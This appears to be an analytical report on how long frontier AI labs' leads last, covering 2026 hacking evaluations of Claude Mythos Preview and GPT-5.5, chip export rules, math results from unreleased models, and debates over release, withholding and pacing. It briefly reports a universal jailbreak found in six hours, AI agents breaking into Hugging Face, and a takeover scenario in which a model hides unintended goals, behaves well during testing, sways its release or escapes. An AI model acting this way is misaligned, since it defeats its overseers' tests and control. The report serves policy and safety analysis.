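Claude Mythos Preview is the best test case for a private lead over rivals, because AISI evaluated both it and its closest competitor. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, the company's Logan Graham expected other companies to release similar ones in six to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after the announcement.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's first comparison. On the hardest of AISI's self-contained hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.4% of the time, and Anthropic's best public model, Opus 4.7, 48.6%.

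AISI also let both models attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Each model started without any passwords and had to steal credentials, move between about 20 computers and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. The network had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

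Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 58 days before GPT-5.5 came out. OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 for at least a few weeks before its release, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in hacking was probably well under two months and may have been close to zero.

Graham's forecast was wrong about OpenAI, which was already close to having a comparable model, as Axios had reported. No lab could have trained one from scratch in 16 days. AISI thinks these hacking skills are a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, labs with roughly equal overall capabilities should acquire them at about the same time. The case also suggests that a lab's own staff can badly misjudge how far ahead they are.

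GPT-5.5 may not have matched Mythos Preview in everything. It scored 158.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161. At 15 points a year, that gap would be roughly two months of progress, though it is well within the uncertainty.

Anthropic then seems to have moved ahead again. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later version of Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with an updated figure of three of ten for GPT-5.5. This difference alone is weak evidence, because if the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, Mythos would lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. But the later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of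 ten attempts.

A rival can match a lab's announced model while the lab's staff are already using a better version. AISI similarly concluded that a later version of an existing model can change its estimate of what the best AI can do. Anyone who counts only new model names will miss some of the leader's progress.

Chinese labs took longer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and planned to publish its weights later that month. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved arbitrary code execution on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

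In August, Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. But on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai might have seemed to have caught up to a defender looking for bugs, but it was still far behind for anyone worried about attacks. Graham's range of six to 18 months may therefore be about right for Chinese labs.

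### How a capability reaches a rival

Rivals can catch up by several routes, and some of them depend on the leader releasing its model.

| Route | How it helps a rival | If the leader never releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel discovery | The rival finds the same advance itself | Still open |
| Hiring | New staff bring their experience | Still open, though fewer people may know the secret |
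| Publication | Papers and product launches reveal what works | Mostly closed |
| Distillation | The rival trains its model on the leader's outputs | Closed, unless partners or intruders pass on outputs |
| Purchased access | The rival uses the leader's model in its own research | Closed |
| Chips | The rival can run more experiments and train larger models | Still open |

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how well some of these routes work for labs with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. It argues that such labs are unlikely to out-invent the leaders. Having few chips forces them to be efficient, but they also need chips to test ideas. The modern language model, the scaling laws that guide its training and the reasoning model all came from OpenAI and Google.

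Hiring may even favour the leaders. Researchers do leave them for smaller labs, but the leaders pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for lower prices in China.

Learning that something is possible can save a rival a lot of time. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The labs that followed o1 with their own reasoning models sometimes used several times less computing power to train them. But even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Labs that copy others also still need to run experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai use much more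 computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

Distillation probably helps labs with few chips the most. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of several, but less than ten. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion from Claude. However, distilled models often have a narrower range of abilities than the original, and a lab still has to train its model by trial and error to make it good at long tasks.

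Kimi K3 may be an example of that narrowness. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and says the hacking results are consistent with the accusation. A model distilled from a public Claude model might well be weak at writing attacks, because Anthropic's safeguards block or redirect many such requests. Moonshot could also have fallen behind in hacking for other reasons.

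Even if a lab never releases its best model, rivals can still try to catch up through parallel discovery, hiring and chips. These routes are most useful to other well-funded frontier labs, while labs with few chips depend more on the routes that secrecy closes. Withholding models would therefore probably widen the leading group's advantage over everyone else more than one leader's advantage over its closest rivals.

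Epoch AI expects that AI help with research could widen that separation even if the difference in chips stayed the same.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese labs could get around part of their chip shortage by using data centres abroad. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in Southeast Asia on American chips that the US bars from sale to China. They could do this because export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. New US guidance in May 2026 covered chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China, but it allowed "bona fide operators" of existing data centres to continue for the time being (Holland & Knight, 2026).

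A stricter rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access completely.

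For a rough estimate of the effect on the lag, suppose a Chinese lab releases a model every six months, and each new model is four months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. The lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. If the lab released only once a year, and each new model still came out four months behind, the lag would grow to 16 months and average ten, three months more than before. With fewer chips, the lab's models might also be weaker, which would increase the lag further.

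This calculation covers one lab in the worst case. Other Chinese labs might release models in the meantime, the US government might grant licences, and smugglers might supply some chips. Chinese manufacturers probably can't fill the gap soon. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce chips with only 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A longer lag would also take time to appear in the measurements, because the first sign of it would be the absence of a new release.

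Anthropic argued in May that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they ended both distillation and Chinese access to restricted chips. Anthropic would benefit commercially from these policies. The November rule covers only part of what it recommended. Even a two-year American lead over China would not give any one American lab a lead over the others, because the rule does not restrict their chip supply.

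### When several labs are ahead together

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a few American labs are close together and everyone else is several months behind. If so, no lab can count on a long lead over all its rivals, and the public doesn't depend on one company's decision to release.

The benefit to the public depends on when the labs release their models. Suppose four equally good labs each improve by 2.5 points a month, and each releases its latest model every eight months. If they space their releases evenly, the public gets a new best model every two months, each 5 points better than the last. If all four release on the same day, the best public score stays the same for eight months and then rises by 20 points, the same jump the public would see from a single secretive lab.

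The labs are more likely to all hold back if they have the same reasons for doing so. If each of four labs had a 30% chance of releasing its best model within some period, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If they all responded to the same concern in the same way, it would be only 30%.

Labs do share some of these concerns. Hacking risks led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and Axios reported similar plans at OpenAI. A chip shortage can also affect several labs at once. Governments can impose a common delay, as the US government partly did when it restricted both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In November, employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to keep future models internal.

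Commercial pressure discourages labs from delaying releases together. The first lab to release can win customers from all the others, who then gain less by waiting. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still limiting access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released Fable 5 less than seven weeks later. Anthropic had always said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, so it may not have been responding to OpenAI.

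Having several labs at the frontier also makes it harder for one of them to mislead everyone about what AI can do. Researchers at a second lab with a similar model can judge whether the first lab's claims are plausible, and they can use their own model to look for security flaws that the other model might exploit. One lab's warning may also apply to the other labs' models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it told the security industry to expect similar models from other companies. It also briefed the US cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Department, so officials learned about more than one company's model.

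These checks have limits. A lab can study a rival's products but not the speed of its internal research, which would be the first thing to change if one lab started to pull ahead. If all the labs have stronger models in-house than they have released, each may also prefer not to draw attention to the practice. The labs would then know roughly how far AI had advanced, while the public and most governments would not.

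Close competition may also make labs less careful. A lab that is a year ahead can spend two months checking a model and still be ten months ahead, but a lab that is one month ahead would fall behind by doing the same. Anthropic warns that a close race between the United States and China would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. The same reasoning applies to competition among American labs, including Anthropic.

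GPT-5.5 gave the public hacking skills similar to those of Mythos Preview. During testing, AISI needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the final version worked before the model came out.

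That doesn't prove that competition made OpenAI hurry. It may have thought its safeguards were good enough, and it later slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra over hacking risks. The Decoder took the similar test results as a sign that Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview might have been unnecessary or had more to do with a shortage of chips. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, its decision limited what Anthropic could achieve by withholding its own model, because defenders had only 16 days between Anthropic's announcement and the public release of a model with similar hacking skills.

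## When a lead of months would matter outside the lab

A model that only a lab's staff can use starts to affect other people when the lab publishes what the model discovers, when the lab and its chosen partners use it to act outside the lab, or when the lab releases it before the rest of the world is ready. All three happened in 2026, and the effects ranged from anger among mathematicians to a surge in software repairs.

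### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematics is the clearest example of how a lab's lead can affect outsiders through published results, because anyone can check a proof without the model that found it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI gave no date for releasing the model.

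The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. It also revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

One of the manuscripts dealt with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. The positions of these points determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Each point has two coordinates, and the conjecture is that the first is exactly 1/2 for all the points that matter. OpenAI's model showed that the first coordinate is never above 7/8, a weaker result that mathematicians call the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

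Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was around 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, but thinks even a current forecast would have been much later than 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI may have solved the most important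 problem in mathematics*) that he had never thought he would live to see even the quasi-Riemann result, and that he found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Prediction markets had given AI less than a 20% chance of winning gold that year, though under slightly stricter rules, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Secrecy explains little of this surprise, because outsiders had seen similar results for 16 months, mostly from models they couldn't use.

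In a later test with ten research-level problems, the best public models solved two, and outsiders who made several models work together solved one more. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight. The companies may have had better models, but other factors could also explain the difference.

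The results then came faster. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). In July Alpöge disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture using Claude Fable, which Anthropic had released the month before, so not every breakthrough needed a secret model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then presented ten results from an internal version of Astra, found with roughly $2,000 worth of tokens. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public about five weeks later.

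An unreleased version of Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the share of the zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic reported this in August and did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". That may have been fair about that one result, but how fast such results were arriving turned out to be a better guide.

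Anthropic did not keep the proof secret for long. Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October, so OpenAI's publication seems to have given a mathematician at a rival lab a starting point, even though the model behind it remained private. The timeline ends on 16 November, and Alpöge published four days later. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he waited until the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Press reports credited an unreleased version of Claude with the proof. Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or computing budget, so outsiders can't tell how much the advance owed to a better model, his guidance or heavy spending.

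The labs' lead has already changed mathematicians' working lives. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent a year on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. After hearing rumours that Anthropic was close to solving a famous problem, OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September, using a powerful internal model and millions of dollars of computing power. It announced a solution a week later. Buckmaster suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

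Before the October release, other mathematicians hurried to publish AI-assisted work so that OpenAI would not beat them to it. An advisory group of leading mathematicians asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI declined, arguing that such tests help it develop tools for mathematics and science.

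How much the Riemann proof matters to everyone else depends on whether the same ability carries over to other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind it to make AI good at anything people can reliably test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI considers it equally possible that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

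### A signature scheme withdrawn in a day

A published result can also disrupt practical plans. Digital signatures let a computer confirm that a message or software update comes from the right sender. Cryptographers are developing new signature schemes that future quantum computers should not be able to break. One of them, HAWK, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

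On 28 July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found with one researcher. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, which is measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude*.

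The designers of HAWK lost years of work, but no users were exposed because nobody had deployed it yet. A similar attack on a widely used signature scheme would have been far more serious, because replacing one across the internet takes years. A lab that found such an attack could also keep it secret and exploit it. HAWK's future users were safe because the attack happened to be found early and because Anthropic chose to publish it.

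### Who could use Mythos, and what they gained

By then Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to look for security flaws for more than three months. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and it grew to more than 200 companies and governments in June. Organisations had by that point been lobbying Anthropic for access for two months, as Axios reported, and security vendors, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure were still scrambling to get it. OpenAI was also vetting defenders for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, so two AI companies were helping to decide which defenders got the best tools.

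Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at what the partners gained. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that Mythos and other frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

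The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the AI tools they had used before.

Epoch AI explains the mixed reports by separating two skills an attacker needs, discovering a flaw and then developing an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it). On an index of about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some sceptics thought the two models were equally good because they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the partners received, or on benchmarks too easy to show a difference between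 the models.

Mythos's advantage in discovering flaws is much less certain. The partners were also spending far more on the search than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. Mythos more clearly helped defenders by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves people time.

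If Epoch AI is right, organisations without access to Mythos lost less than the lobbying suggests. They could have searched their own software with models already on sale, provided they could pay for it. The restriction would have mattered more to attackers, because it denied them the skill in which Mythos was furthest ahead.

### Release before others are ready

When a lab releases a model without effective safeguards, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Epoch AI expects that if skills like Mythos's became widely available, organisations would have to fix security flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

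Suppose a company needs 90 days to fix the flaws that a new model could exploit, and starts work when the lab announces the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. If attackers get a similar model that soon, the company is exposed for 74 days. Claude Fable 5 launched 63 days after the same announcement, and a gap of that length would leave the company exposed for 27 days. If the lab says nothing until release day, the company is exposed for all 90. A lead can therefore protect outsiders, but only if they know about it and use the time.

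Sceptics of the Mythos warnings have pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5 didn't cause a catastrophe. That is some evidence that the world can cope with a capability increase of this size. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was weaker at writing exploits than the version of Mythos Preview the partners had, so its release was a fairly mild test.

### Could a lead of months be decisive?

The most extreme possibility is a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had mostly associated this with an AI that improves very suddenly. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argued that it could also happen more gradually. In 2019, Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.

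His argument begins with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, because a single iron-hulled steamship could defeat whole fleets of the older kind. To compare armies from different periods, he borrowed the rating system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He concluded that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power with a 30-year lead over everyone else could have conquered the world. No power ever had such a lead, because the great powers kept up with one another. England tried to ban the export of its early industrial technology, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out.

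Kokotajlo then supposed that AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast. A lead of 3 years at the lower speed, or 0.3 years at the higher one, would matter as much as a 30-year lead did before. He also thought an AI company could keep its secrets better than a whole economy could.

The same division shows how fast progress would have to be for the leads in this debate to reach his threshold:

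| Lead in calendar time | Speed-up needed to make it worth 30 years |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 90 times |
| 8 months | 45 times |
| 1 year | 30 times |
| 3 years | 10 times |

METR estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic in autumn 2026, which would make a four-month lead equal to eight months of progress at the normal pace. The estimate also covers only AI models, while Kokotajlo's comparison requires weapons and industry to advance at the higher speed too. No speedup measured so far is close to his threshold, though that could change quickly if research sped up as much as it does in *AI 2027*.

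Kokotajlo later corrected himself, noting that a lead in calendar time tends to shrink when everyone speeds up, which weakens his case. But a reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked whether power might depend on how much more the leader has achieved rather than how many months ahead it is, and Kokotajlo thought that might be the better model. If so, the gap in power between two labs that stay three months apart could keep growing as both accelerate.

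### Companies and states

Paul Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically until it could easily win a war, and that this could happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerates. But he didn't think a company could do it. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large share of the world's spending, and by then it would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

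Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter is less than a thousandth of the world's economic output, and it would have to double about ten times to reach half. But Kokotajlo considers income a poor measure of power. The Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's wealth and population and ruled it within three years.

Kokotajlo mainly answered that a company wouldn't need to fight a state. He imagined it gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism, which its technology would make more effective, and perhaps through some dirty tricks. He usually assumed that the company's own AI had already taken over the company. He was also sceptical that rivals would unite to stop the leader. To keep their shared research from leaking to the leader, they would have to put a few people in charge, and their coalition would become one more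 project that might come to dominate.

By 2021 Kokotajlo had become less interested in decisive advantages than in points of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a bad outcome. Such a point might come well before anyone could conquer the world.

### Factories, submarines and slow adoption

The leads in Kokotajlo's historical examples consisted of ships, aircraft and the factories that built them. An AI lab might design a better weapon in weeks, but someone would still have to manufacture it. One reader objected that even the German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the older economy couldn't supply it. Kokotajlo thought the army would have conquered western Europe before that happened and used the industry there.

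Nuclear weapons would also limit what a lead could achieve. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, told Rodriguez that no state can fully impose its will on an opponent that can retaliate with a devastating nuclear strike. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited power over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. An attacker would have to destroy all the opponent's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or shoot down the missiles to escape that limit.

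Submarines make the first option especially hard. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, radar hardly works under water, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If AI gave an attacker a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even at 99% each, the attack would fail about one time in ten. No government could rehearse it against the real target. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think hacking the communications network is a more plausible way to prevent retaliation, but an attacker couldn't test that in advance either.

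Governments are also slow to adopt new technology. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve an AI model for its most sensitive work. He cites reports that the military planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. At that pace, a lead of a few months would be over before the military could use it. Graylin also points out that the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not gain permanent dominance.

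Graylin's other example is weaker. He argues that any hacking advantage from Mythos was brief because GPT-5.5 soon matched it, but Epoch AI later found that the version of Mythos given to partners was still well ahead at developing exploits.

Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than other states can adapt. New missile defences or thousands of underwater sensors would be visible, and rivals would have time to respond. Better software for analysing satellite pictures and intercepted signals might go unnoticed, so a rival might not know its missile launchers had become easier to find. A secret lead in software could therefore leave a rival unusually vulnerable for a time, even if the lead fell far short of giving the leader control of the world.

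These limits apply mainly to one state trying to dominate another. Submarines don't protect a government from a domestic company that advises its officials and runs its software, and such a company wouldn't need new factories to influence the government. That makes Kokotajlo's reply to Christiano harder to dismiss than his comparison of armies. The reply is also more speculative, because he bases it on how often small groups have taken control of large ones and hasn't shown how a company with a few months' lead would do it.

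## Whether labs should release, withhold or disclose their strongest models

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 while its own staff went on using the model. The delay kept a dangerous tool from attackers, but it also prolonged the period in which only Anthropic and its partners had the model. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether the delay was justified. Some want labs to release their strongest models sooner. Others want labs to withhold those models, to withhold them but report what they can do, or to build the next ones more slowly.

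### Releasing sooner

The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a lab should not delay a release unless it also slows its development and internal use of AI. In the AI takeover scenario it describes, a lab uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor, which the lab then releases. If the first model has goals its makers never intended, it can pass them on to the successor, so a safety test just before release comes too late. A successor capable of taking over might also behave well during the test, influence the decision to release it, or escape.

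Early release also lets society see what AI can do, spreads power more widely, and gives outside safety researchers better models to study and work with. According to the post, access for a short list of partners provides few of these benefits, and Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. Once models can do nearly all AI research, the writer would want labs to release each one before using it for their own research.

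Release would shrink the leader's lead, but the writer concedes that it would also speed up research across the whole industry, which is a serious drawback. The other main objection is misuse. The writer thinks delaying release helps against misuse in the near term, may or may not help over the next one to five years, and probably does harm after that. The case for early release is therefore strongest when a model's main danger is that it speeds up AI research, and weaker when the model can write working cyberattacks and its safeguards are easy to bypass, as GPT-5.5's were during testing.

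### Keeping the model back

The best argument for withholding a model is that defenders can use it before attackers do. In the most ambitious version, a lab would never release a model stronger than those already public, so approved defenders would always have something better than the public could buy. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that this might be the best protection against misuse for some time, but it would take discipline and cost a great deal of revenue. If the public model later improved suddenly anyway, society would be less prepared than if the model had improved gradually.

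The argument applies better to hacking than to biology. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against, but a public model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hampering defenders much. In computer security, defenders often need the same help as attackers, and a period of restricted access can give it to defenders first, which refusals cannot do. That head start lasts only until a rival releases a similar model, which OpenAI did 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

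Withholding also does not slow the lab's own use of the model. In September Elon Musk supported a call to slow AI development, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies only withheld capabilities, the gap between their internal and public models would keep widening.

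On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The pause widens the gap between the models Anthropic has and those the public can use, but the training delay limits how large that gap can get.

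### Building the next model more slowly

Musk was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

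His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each lab. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

In November Amodei added proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The one most relevant to a compounding lead would bar a lab for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

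Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 45 days, roughly Anthropic's pace between July and October. Without a waiting period, its researchers always have the newest model, which is 22 days old on average. With a 14-day wait, the model they use is 36 days old on average. With a 75-day wait, it is 97 days old on average, and one or two newer models are finished but not yet available for their work.

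The public waited between one and four months for comparable models in 2026. With a 75-day wait, rivals could therefore sometimes buy a model before its maker's own researchers were allowed to build on it. This comes close to what the AI Futures Project wants, without hurrying the release. If every lab had the same wait, the leader's clock-time lead would stay about the same, but each speed-up would arrive later. Enforcing the exemption would be the hard part, because work on understanding or controlling models can also make them more capable.

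Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would apply a limit earlier, during pretraining. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes the measure he proposed on 22 November. A model's perplexity is lower the better it predicts text, and OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, L, measured on its own private code. Assuming natural logarithms, e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token:

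| Model or range | L | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Labs would promise not to cross an agreed limit until they reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A lab would reach the limit before its staff had a finished model, so the limit would hold back internal and public models alike. It would also shrink a lead, because a rival three months behind could keep going while the leader waited.

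But it would do so only in pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at length makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could stay under the limit and still pull ahead through later training. Labs also use different data, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. Pachocki did not give a value or starting date for the limit, and Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no other lab that had publicly responded.

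Critics of these plans mostly ask who would enforce them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worries about the officials who could shut AI down, and expects rules for a few rich labs to entrench those labs. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar thinks slower development is not enough and wants to ban AI that people can't control.

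Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, since one company that refused to comply could endanger everyone. Governments have so far given him little encouragement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Devor reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down but that he doubted competitors would join. A lab that slows down alone gives up part of its lead, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

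### What the law makes labs report

Another approach would let a lab keep its model private but require it to disclose what it has. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* examines how far the rules, as they stood in January 2026, required this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain nearly identical provisions, though *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that RAISE takes effect only at the start of 2027. The European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice that companies can sign.

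| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are models used only in-house covered? | Yes, but some duties depend on undefined "extensive" use | The same, if the lab develops or runs the model at least partly in New York | Probably, if the company puts the system into service for its "own use" |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | The same | None on a fixed schedule; the company reassesses when it judges that a model has changed materially |
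| Detailed report on a model | Before outsiders get the model | The same | When the company places the model on the market |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

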